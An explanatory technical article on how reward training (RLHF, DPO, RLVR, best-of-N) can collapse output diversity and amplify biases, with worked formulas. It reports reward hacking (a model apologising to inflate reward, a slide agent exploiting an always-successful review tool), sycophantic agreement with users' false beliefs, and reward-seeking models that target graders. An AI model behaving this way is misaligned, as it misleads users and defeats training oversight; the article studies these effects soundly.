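# How reward optimisation can erode meaning and epistemic quality in trained model outputs

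## Learned rewards and what makes an answer informative

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this second stage uses rewards. A program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, the program can check the result. An open question has no reference answer to check against, so developers train a second model on people's judgements of which answer is better and use its score as the reward.

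That score is an imperfect proxy for what the developers wanted. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the signs of excessive optimisation in early chat models: stock phrases, repetition, hedging, needless apologies, and sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false or unsound beliefs. Lambert also calls it an open question which errors in training produce these faults. Possible causes include the reward, the human ratings behind it, the example answers that the model imitated beforehand, and the choice of data.

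### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The first, Llama 3.1 405B Base, is a base model, trained only to predict text. It extends the prompt as if it were part of a document, giving the right name, George W. Bush, then moving on to the governor of Florida and fragments about a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. The second, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a finished one.

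Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but from questions paired with good answers, until it reliably answers questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose three-step recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models. A model can therefore pick up habits of content and style before it is trained on any reward.

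Next come ratings. Suppose the model offers two replies to the president prompt: A gives the name and the dates, B only the name. A rater picks A. In the simplest set-up the rater records neither the reason nor the strength of the preference. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number r for each answer. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons:

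P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. This is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Accuracy, tone, length and layout influence the learned scores only through their effect on which answer raters chose.

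In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To stop the model from wandering too far, developers subtract a cost for distance from the starting model, usually the SFT model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

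The KL divergence here is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's own answers. If training has made an answer three times as likely, the logarithm is about 1.1, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.11 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it is the same whether the change makes the answers better or worse.

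Developers also use three relatives of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Because the objective above has an exact solution, DPO can train directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which returns 1 for a correct final answer or passed tests and 0 otherwise. This removes raters' taste from the reward, but also leaves out everything in the answer that the check does not test. Best-of-N selection draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Training recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts, so readers cannot tell from its finished answers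 which stage produced a particular trait.

### Four properties and their measures

Epistemic quality is the extent to which answers are true, calibrated, informative and representative of the range of defensible answers. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another, so each needs to be measured separately.

Truth has the simplest measure, accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Seven right answers out of ten gives an accuracy of 0.7. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which many of the prompts people care about lack.

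Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better on both. Here are ten answers, seven of them right, under three ways of stating confidence:

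| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 on the seven right answers, 0.10 on the three wrong | 0.065 | 0.005 |

The middle row has a perfect ECE but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, in which confidence is right on average but fails to separate successes from failures. The confidences in the bottom row separate them completely but have a worse ECE. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation, called discrimination, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) splits the score into a part for each. The paper also criticises ECE for depending on an arbitrary choice of bins.

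Neither ECE nor the Brier score can replace accuracy. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with one kind of confidence reward learned to give an invalid answer, with a stated confidence of zero, nearly every time. Its ECE, Brier score and accuracy were all 0.00. A model trained with a reward built on the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

To measure the variety of repeated answers to the same prompt, researchers turn each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), such that texts with similar meanings lie close together, then average the distance over all pairs. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively distinct answers the set contains. Suppose six stories fall into groups, identical within a group and completely different across groups. If there are two groups of three, nine of the fifteen pairs differ and the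 average distance is 0.6. If the groups have four, one and one stories, the average is the same, but the Vendi score rises from 2.0 to 2.4. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score because it reflects the number of different ideas, not just the average distance between them.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from the open Olmo 3 models. The base model gave about 3.4 effectively distinct answers and the fully post-trained ones about 1.8. Counting words would have been misleading, because on story prompts one of the post-trained models produced much the same story in many different phrasings. It scored 0.80 on an index of varied wording, against 0.23 for the base model, but the average distance in meaning between its answers was 0.20, against 0.54 for the base model.

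More variety is not always better. Some of a base model's variety comes from different mistakes, so where an answer key exists, Karouzos and colleagues also measure distance among the correct answers alone. A model can also scatter its answers too widely. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide the chance that two of a model's answers coincide by the same chance for a human population. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it offers more. On programming problems, where they scored structural similarity instead of exact matches, their four models started out between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level.

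Meaning, the fourth property, is whether the text carries information that a reader can use for the question at hand. Its measures are the least settled. A judge can measure it directly by counting the distinct, relevant claims and dividing by the number of words. Tülu's reply about the president makes four claims in 26 words, or 0.15 per word. The same four claims spread over 130 words would score 0.03, though they would be just as true. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes an automatic substitute, idea density, which estimates the number of ideas by counting parts of speech such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, then divides by the number of words. Idea density is easy to compute, but it does not distinguish relevant remarks from irrelevant ones.

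Length also confounds comparisons between models. Longer texts reuse words, so simple counts make them look less varied than they are, and post-trained models tend to write longer texts. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) therefore tracked how unpredictable each token is as answers get longer. In base models, longer answers tended to be more predictable per token. Post-training mostly shifted this relation in the opposite direction, even where total unpredictability fell. This is evidence against the idea that the extra length is mere padding, but it is only indirect evidence about meaning, since a token can be hard to predict without being informative.

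### Kinds of failure

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, without raising true quality, or while lowering it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into flawed reward signals and loopholes in the training environment. Many of the flawed signals come from reward models for text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained apologised persistently and received inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed.

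Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Some reward hacking can occur before this stage, because a model may pick up a habit of padding early in training and still improve overall. Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimised model really does score higher on the reward model, on new prompts as well as old, and that the fault lies in the metric.

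In mode collapse, a model's answers concentrate on a few options although many others are as good. This can happen even when the reward is accurate and the favoured answers deserve their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classifies mode collapse in image generators as reward hacking, but the two need different fixes, because a more accurate reward addresses hacking and may leave the concentration unchanged. They can also occur together. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent being trained to make slides earned a small bonus for each successful step, and its review tool reported success whatever the state of the slides. With β set to zero, the agent ended up calling that tool repeatedly.

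Training a model on text from an earlier model can lose rare content even when no reward is involved. The new model doesn't learn rare content that the sample happens to miss, and repeating the process loses more of it. The literature often calls this model collapse, a term easily confused with mode collapse. Because so much SFT data now comes from other models, a drop in variety between a base model and its finished version could be partly due to the machine-made data, the reward, or both.

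### Why single answers hide mode collapse

Suppose ten different stories each deserve a score of 8. A model that writes all ten equally often averages 8, and so does a model that always writes the same one, even though it offers one effective choice instead of ten. Grading more answers does not reveal this difference if the grader scores each answer separately, because measuring similarity requires comparing answers with each other. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes the same point about the usual training dashboard, which shows rising reward and high scores for individual outputs but does not measure how much the outputs vary.

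Accuracy and preference scores can stay high while outputs become less diverse. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of outputs collapsed. In the Olmo 3 comparison, an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the number of effectively distinct stories had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. In Lambert's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were each asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both chose the title "The Optimistic Goldfish" and called the fish "bright and bold". One pair of poems proves little, but a rater who saw only one of them would have had no reason to mark it down.

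### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that an objective favours concentrated answers even when its reward is accurate. Real training may not meet those assumptions. Audits of ratings and reward models compare answers that have the same content but differ in length, tone or familiarity. They show which of these features raise the score, but not how far a model in training would exploit them.

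Training experiments can establish what caused a change, at least for the models and tasks tested, because the experimenter changes the reward or β and holds the rest fixed. Comparisons of training stages measure saved copies of one model after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. They show at which stage a change appeared, but not whether the method or the data caused it, because each stage changes both.

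Studies of released models describe what users get, but the researchers usually have no access to the training behind it. Trials of remedies infer the cause of a fault from what fixes it. If correcting the reward's bias toward length shortens the answers and keeps their content, the reward was probably at least part of the cause, although a remedy can also suppress a fault that began elsewhere.

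## Why the mathematics of reward training favours a few answers

Training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and this objective has an exact solution. Given the rewards and the starting model, a short calculation gives the probability of every answer in the best possible trained model, so one can check whether its answers would be varied before training it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) did this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They concluded that under common settings the best possible model often would not give varied answers, even with unlimited computing power and good data.

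### The optimum in closed form

Fix one prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability onto answer y changes this total, per unit moved, by r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β. At the maximum, that quantity has to be the same for every answer. Otherwise, taking probability from an answer where it is low and giving it to one where it is high would still raise the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

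p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, training on reward alone ends in a degenerate distribution.

Here is the formula applied to three answers whose rewards differ slightly:

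| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.00008 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.9999 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.000000001 |

Rewards enter the formula only after division by β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A given β is large or small only relative to the spread of the rewards.

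The formula rests on the assumptions that training reaches the maximum and that the model can give any answer any probability, independently of the others. Real training satisfies neither assumption exactly.

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B are equally likely under the starting model, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, it exceeds 10^43 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

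Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training is meant to concentrate outputs to some extent, so that the model stops giving answers that raters clearly dislike. But at β = 0.01, even this near-tie is enough to make the model almost never produce the lower-scoring answer, and a gap that small could easily be an error in the reward model.

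When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the starting ratio stays the same at any β. This is the normal situation in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 30% of the time, with a classical argument 2% of the time, and gets it wrong 68% of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.1, it uses coordinates 93.7% of the time and the classical argument 6.2% of the time, and gets the problem wrong 0.01% of the time. Both correct methods have become about three times as likely, so the ratio between them is still 15 to 1. Lowering β further removes the last wrong answers but doesn't change this ratio. This result is milder than the paper's title suggests, because the optimum keeps the starting model's imbalance among equally rewarded answers without adding to it.

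In the remaining case, one answer has the higher reward and another starts out more probable. The two are equally likely at only one value of β, the reward gap divided by the gap in starting log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-scoring one started about 6.7 times as likely. These become equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. According to the formula, the lower-scoring answer leads by 1.3 to 1 at β = 0.15, while the higher-scoring one leads by 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10 and by about ten billion to one at β = 0.01. Tuning β therefore mostly decides which answer dominates, and only a narrow range of values keeps both answers likely.

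Changing the penalty does not remove the problem. Some developers reverse the KL divergence, averaging over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's, hoping that the trained model will cover more of the starting model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different formula, but equally rewarded answers still keep their starting ratio. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness does not change the exponential effect of reward gaps.

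### When raters prefer familiar text

So far, equally good answers have earned equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice they don't, because of typicality bias, the preference of raters for familiar, predictable text among answers of equal correctness. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and take easily processed statements to be truer. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a stand-in for familiarity and write the learned reward as

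r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the closed form gives a factor of e^(α log p₀(y)/β), which equals p₀(y)^(α/β). It merges with the p₀(y) already there:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

With no bias, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their starting ratio. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. If one of two equally good answers starts out twice as likely as the other, it ends up 2⁶, or 64, times as likely, and the less familiar answer falls from a third of the pair's probability to 1.5%. Five equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% end at about 69, 23, 6, 1 and 0.1%. The effective number of choices, defined as one divided by the chance that two draws give the same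 joke, drops from 4.4 to 1.9.

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias in the data a fundamental cause of the loss, and it would operate even if the reward model reproduced human ratings perfectly. But α enters the exponent only through α/β, so its effect also depends on the strength of the penalty. The same biased ratings that give γ = 6 at β = 0.1 give γ = 1.5 at β = 1, where the 2 to 1 pair would end at 2.8 to 1. Because the bias in the data and the weakness of the penalty multiply each other, neither accounts for a fixed share of the loss.

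The worked case also depends on applying α to the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α, at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, from the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.5 on the average is equivalent to 0.005 on the total. At β = 0.1 that makes γ 1.05 instead of 6, and the 2 to 1 pair ends at about 2.1 to 1. Long answers often differ in probability by far more than a factor of two, so an exponent slightly above 1 can still matter, but the estimates do not support an exponent of 6 for long texts. The derivation also assumes that training starts from the same model that is used to measure familiarity. If training starts from an SFT model instead, the formula becomes the SFT model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β, which favours familiar text in the same way but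 does not purely sharpen either model.

### Majorities and minorities

Raters also disagree with one another for reasons that have nothing to do with familiarity. Slocum and colleagues ask what happens when a share q of the population prefers answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces the split, which requires e^(r(A) − r(B)) = q/(1 − q). The closed form raises this to the power 1/β:

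p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

If people prefer one answer to another by 80/20, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so a model that began with no leaning would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Under the same conditions, a 51/49 split becomes 60/40, and at β = 0.01 it becomes 98/2. DPO has the same optimum, so these results also hold without a separate reward model.

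Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, assuming that a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% tax cuts for the wealthy. If all four answers start out equally likely, the formula at β = 0.1 gives the minimum wage a probability above 99.99%. A reader who asked the model repeatedly would mistake a bare majority view for a consensus. The result also affects calibration, because if an answer's probability is used to measure confidence, the optimal model has near-total confidence in whatever most raters liked, whether or not they were right.

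This amplification can help when a question has a correct answer. If 80% of raters choose the right answer and the other 20% make a mistake, settling on the majority's choice removes the mistakes, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, where raters often disagreed, and much of the disagreement was probably noise. But the formula treats a mistake and a considered minority opinion alike, because the ratings record only which answer each rater chose.

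The starting model can distort the balance of opinion even when β doesn't. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) begin with the case of no penalty, in which the trained model always gives the answer preferred by a 51% majority. They then assume a perfect reward model and set β to 1, the value at which the reward part of the formula matches the raters' split exactly. The trained model's odds still equal the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the starting model favours apples by 90 to 10. The odds are then 9 × 7/3, or 21 to 1, and the trained model picks apples 95% of the time. If the starting model instead favours oranges by 90 to 10, the trained model picks apples only 21% of the time, even though most people prefer them.

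Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one of two answers almost no probability and the minority preference almost disappears. They generated random pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model's relative probability for an answer within a pair was very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's split was more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the answer grows. This weakens the inference from answers to opinions, because an opinion's probability is the sum over all the ways of phrasing it. Two opinions can be equally likely even if any two particular texts expressing them differ in probability by a factor of thousands.

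### Drift on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training instead of its end point. They leave out the KL penalty and consider a model that simply maximises average reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call expected return. The model has an adjustable score z for each answer, and probabilities are proportional to e^z. Define the advantage a of an answer as its reward minus the current average reward. Raising an answer's score by a little raises the average reward in proportion to p × a, so gradient training moves each score at that rate. Since the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j is just the difference between their scores,

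rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The update to an answer's score is therefore multiplied by the answer's current probability. In the geometry example, the average reward starts at 0.32 and both correct methods have an advantage of 0.68. The coordinate method's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.20, and the classical argument's at 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014. Both methods earn the same reward, but the model produces the coordinate method more often, so training reinforces it more often. The ratio of their probabilities begins to widen from 15 to 1, and as the coordinate method becomes more probable, its share of the reinforcement grows.

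Sinha and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A standard algorithm found both goals early in training, but eventually went almost only to the one with 35 paths. In text, the equivalent would be an idea that the model can phrase in many ways competing with one that it can phrase in only a few.

The equation supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable. If every possible answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the answers' probabilities would not change, so the drift requires some worse answers and slows as they disappear. Where rewards differ, a leading answer's advantage shrinks towards zero as it takes over, because the average reward approaches its own. A rarer, better answer keeps a positive advantage and eventually recovers in the exact mathematics,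 though a real training run may end long before then. The equation therefore doesn't support the paper's description of a point of no return once one answer pulls ahead.

The claim that collapse does not depend on the algorithm is also too broad. In the paper's abstract, the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, but the theorem gives a different law. Natural gradient algorithms do follow the abstract's law in this simple setting, so equally rewarded answers keep their ratio.

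The larger limitation of Sinha and colleagues' argument is that it leaves out the KL penalty. They write that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse, but adding it changes the objective. The maximum is then the closed form again, and the two geometry methods return to 15 to 1. Their argument applies most directly when developers set β to zero, as in the slide-making example from the previous section.

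Even so, a small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that drift can occur with the penalty in place. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either number in the right format. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their starting ratio. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up printing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to print, but some settled on 2. No value of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one at the optimum, so the runs that settled on 2 must have drifted for some other reason, such as chance in the sampling.

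*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was already probable, and that the gain is proportional to its starting probability. Proportional gains alone would leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so the collapse onto a few answers comes from the rare correct answers that training fails to raise at all. No explanation is settled, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several competing ones, including one that attributes the collapse to a tendency for probable answers to have high advantages, which steadily reduces the model's randomness.

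### Why nonzero probability is weak protection

The standard defence of the KL penalty is that it keeps every answer possible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) state this as a theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model, the generator, to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them, and they need the generator's errors to stay varied. Their two-line proof multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an exponential. Both are positive, so the product is too. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

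The theorem is correct, but it sets no lower limit on an answer's probability. At odds of 64 to 1, 16 draws give about a 22% chance of seeing the rarer answer. An even chance takes about 15,000 draws at 22,000 to 1, and more than 700,000 at the million to one produced by an 80/20 split of raters. All of these distributions satisfy the theorem. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

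The penalty for giving up variety is also finite and often small. If a starting model writes ten stories equally often, a model that always writes the same one of them has a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.3, from the starting model. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points of reward. If one story scores just 0.03 more than the other nine, always writing it gives a higher reward after the penalty than keeping the original spread. The exact optimum would leave each of the other nine with a probability of only about 3.4%.

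Training from samples weakens the protection further. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that the model learns only from its own outputs, so once it stops producing some kind of image, those images no longer contribute to the updates. The same holds for a language model that learns from its own answers. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly never appear during training, so it will not be rewarded. The KL penalty usually doesn't help either, because developers estimate it from the same samples.

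How well the closed form describes a real model therefore depends on its two assumptions. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that the optimum is a free-form distribution, which a network with a fixed set of weights can only approximate. A language model's answers all depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show why this could matter by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Under the usual KL divergence, the curve settles on one peak, whereas a flexible model covers both. They expect large language models to behave like the flexible model.

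Stopping before the optimum usually helps preserve variety, and can leave the model with more of it than the formula predicts, because a short run keeps the model closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues grant that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, although the run is still heading for the same target. Sampling can also leave a model with less variety than the formula predicts, as the runs that settled on a single number show.

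## How an error in the reward grows under training, in theory

Under Goodhart's law, usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, using a measure as a target spoils it. Some errors in a measure do no damage, however, and the law doesn't identify which ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case. If a faulty reward adds 5 points to every answer, the ranking stays the same and training produces the same model as the correct reward would. An error matters only if it favours some answers over others.

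### Which behaviours become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact rule for how training changes the rate of any behaviour. It follows from the closed-form optimum, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by the weight e^(r/β)/Z. Averaged over the starting model's answers, this weight is 1. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for all others. The rate before training is the average of g, and the rate after training is the average of g times the weight. The difference is

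change in rate = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the behaviour have a higher average weight than answers without it. The behaviour can be anything an observer could detect in an answer, such as an apology, a made-up citation or agreement with a false belief.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement 1 point and correction 0.5. At β = 0.25, the exponentials are e^4, or 54.6, for agreement and e^2, or 7.4, for correction. Their average, weighted by the starting probabilities, is Z = 21.6. Because the model either agrees or corrects, the covariance is the product of the two starting probabilities and the gap between the exponentials, which is 0.3 × 0.7 × 47.2 = 9.9. Dividing by Z gives 0.46, so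 agreement rises by 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

The average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.88, while the share of truthful answers falls from 70% to 24%. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.45, which gives a penalty of 0.11 points, about half the increase in reward. Wahi argues more generally that distance from the starting model does not determine how much harm an error does, because a small move can concentrate probability on a fault that was already common.

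The formula contains the product of the two starting probabilities, which is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears in a model that is confident of its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This depends on β. With the same reward gap of 0.5, the final rates of agreement are:

| Starting rate of agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
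|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.7% | 13% |

In each column, the odds of agreement rise by the same factor, whatever the starting rate. For a model that initially agrees with the false belief 1% of the time, the factor of 7.4 at β = 0.25 raises agreement to only about 7%, but the factor of 148 at β = 0.1 raises it to about 60%. Initial confidence in the right answer therefore protects a model only if the reward gap is small relative to β.

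Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selecting the best of N answers changes the rate of a behaviour by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). In the example, selection returns an agreeing answer unless all N draws are corrections, so the rate is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for four draws and 99.7% for sixteen. The size of the reward gap makes no difference because selection uses only the ranking, so agreement would rise just as much if it scored 0.501 and correction 0.5.

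Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in reward between agreeing and corrective answers predicts whether optimisation will increase or reduce agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection from a second model's answers increased agreement as N grew, and on the others it reduced agreement. Much of this result was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it also shows that a gap measured on answers a model was instructed to write can predict the change in another model's ordinary answers. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain, because the instruction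 to agree may also have made the tone more encouraging, and the reward models may have favoured the tone itself.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

In the example, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. To find when raters' choices produce such a gap, Shapira and colleagues consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and they average these over the pairs that the starting model would produce. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward, so a positive average means that agreeing answers receive more reward on average.

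The bias is towards whatever the user has said, not towards one side of an issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of users from both sides could still teach the reward model to favour agreement. Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, and that separate raters would reduce the bias, but they did not test this.

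Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean reward, because the gap in mean reward depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 90% of cases, but only 1% do in the other 10%, where the agreeing answer is blatantly wrong. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so its mean reward is lower. If the reward model fits the preferences imperfectly, the gap can also have the wrong sign. To guarantee a higher mean reward for agreement, the average log-odds in its favour must exceed a margin that grows with the fitting error. If all the preference shares lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions miss them by two percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22, equivalent to about a 55.5% preference, is enough.

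The condition predicts the effect of training only when the penalty is strong. Shapira and colleagues derive it for weak optimisation, where the change in a behaviour's rate is approximately its covariance with the reward itself, divided by β. Under stronger optimisation, the blatantly wrong answers soon disappear from the model's output and no longer offset the others. In the last example, agreement starts at 30% and falls only if β is above about 10. At β = 0.25 it rises to 66%, even though agreeing answers have a lower mean reward than corrective ones.

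### How a trait spreads across tasks

The covariance theorem treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that earns reward on one task can appear on others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to measure and compare explanations that they had mostly argued about in words.

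A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and produces that. This trait could carry the error in a reward to every task that uses the same grader. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out very rare. This is because working out what scores well can earn reward on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one.

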